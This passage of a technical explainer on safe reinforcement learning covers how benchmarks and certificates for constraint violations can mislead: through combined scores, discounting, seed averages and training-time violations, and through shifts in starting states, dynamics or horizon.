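Combined scores can also hide violations. Ji and colleagues compare software implementations by dividing the average reward across ten tasks by the average cost, so extra reward raises the score even when the policy is infeasible. Their version of constrained policy optimisation exceeded the limit in all four navigation tasks and scored 0.56. Another implementation, which used a method with Lagrange multipliers, exceeded the limit in only two of the ten tasks but scored 0.46.

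The benchmark formally defines a feasible policy by its discounted cost over an infinite run, with a discount factor of 0.99, but its scores use undiscounted episode totals. Suppose an episode has 1,000 steps and every unsafe step costs 1. A policy that is unsafe only in the last 500 steps has a total cost of 500 and a discounted cost of about 0.65. A policy that is unsafe in a quarter of its steps, spread evenly, has a lower total cost of 250 but a higher discounted cost of about 25. A designer who trains with discounted costs therefore needs to test the undiscounted total separately.

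### What a report should include

Many runs can violate the limit even when the mean cost is just below it, so a report should include the violation rate with a confidence interval. It should also include the excess cost, averaged over all runs and over the violating runs alone, because the violation rate doesn't measure how large the violations are.

An average over seeds can also hide failures. Tangri and Calliess trained each of several methods with 30 seeds, under a rule that no more than 2% of runs may exceed the cost limit. In IcyLake, a small grid task with slippery squares, one method had an average violation rate of 2.0%, but only 53% of its seeds met the 2% limit. Their own method averaged 1.6%, and 87% of its seeds met the limit. The worst seed matters because a company usually deploys one trained policy, which may not be typical.

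Testing a claim about a training method requires many seeds, and more test runs of each policy cannot replace them. If a researcher tests five trained policies on 10,000 runs each and finds all five feasible, the researcher can conclude only, at 95% confidence, that the method produces infeasible policies less than about 45% of the time. If 30 out of 30 policies are feasible, the bound falls to about 10%. A company that wants to deploy one particular policy instead needs many runs of that policy, and results from other seeds are of little use.

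Violations during training need to be counted separately from those of the final policy. If the violation rate falls steadily from 60% to zero over 10,000 training runs, about 3,000 of them break the limit, even though the final policy may pass every test. Those violations do no physical harm in a simulator, but each could be an accident on a factory floor. Tangri and Calliess report the average violation rate over the second half of training, which shows whether a method stays safe after it has settled but leaves out early exploration. Ji and colleagues found that PPO with a Lagrange multiplier alternated between very safe and very unsafe behaviour more than constrained policy optimisation did. An average over all of training would hide such swings.

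### When a certificate no longer applies

A statistical certificate covers one policy under one distribution of starting states, one set of dynamics and one horizon. Retraining the policy, removing its randomness or changing its memory creates a different policy that needs its own test.

Like average wear, the violation rate depends on how common each starting state is. Suppose a van exceeds its wear limit on 8% of rough-road days and never on smooth-road days. The violation rate is then 0.8% if a tenth of days are rough, and 4% at a depot where half are. If the designer knows that no starting state has become more than $r$ times as likely, multiplying the old upper bound by $r$ gives a valid new one. Here $r = 5$, so a certified bound of 1% becomes 5%. If the van now starts on a kind of road that never occurred in the test, the certificate gives no bound for those days.

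Changes in the dynamics can accumulate over a run. If the probability of any set of next states changes by at most $\eta$ at each step, the violation rate over $H$ steps can rise by up to $H\eta$. With 1,000 steps and a change of 0.001 per step, this bound is 1, so it no longer limits the violation rate. In the two-step delivery, suppose the chance of wear from a fast step rises from 50% to 60%. The driver who takes the risk 40% of the time after seeing wear of 2 now exceeds the limit in $0.6 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 = 14.4\%$ of runs instead of 10%. The driver who always obeys the gauge still never exceeds it, because the possible outcomes are the same and only their odds have changed.

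Curcio and colleagues trained and certified separate policies for versions of their tasks with noise in sensors and motors. The minimum reward they could certify fell from 12,240 to about 10,978 for the humanoid, and from 6,482 to about 4,722 for a two-legged walker. The certificates for the noisy tasks apply to that level and type of noise, and a worn motor or faulty sensor may behave differently.

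A longer horizon gives the policy more opportunities to fail. If a delivery robot has a 1% chance of a violation in each 1,000-step shift, independently of earlier shifts, its chance of at least one violation over five shifts is about 4.9%. The increase can be far larger when a resource, such as battery charge, runs down. If a robot's battery always lasts 1,000 steps but never 1,100, the robot passes every 1,000-step test but fails every 1,100-step run.
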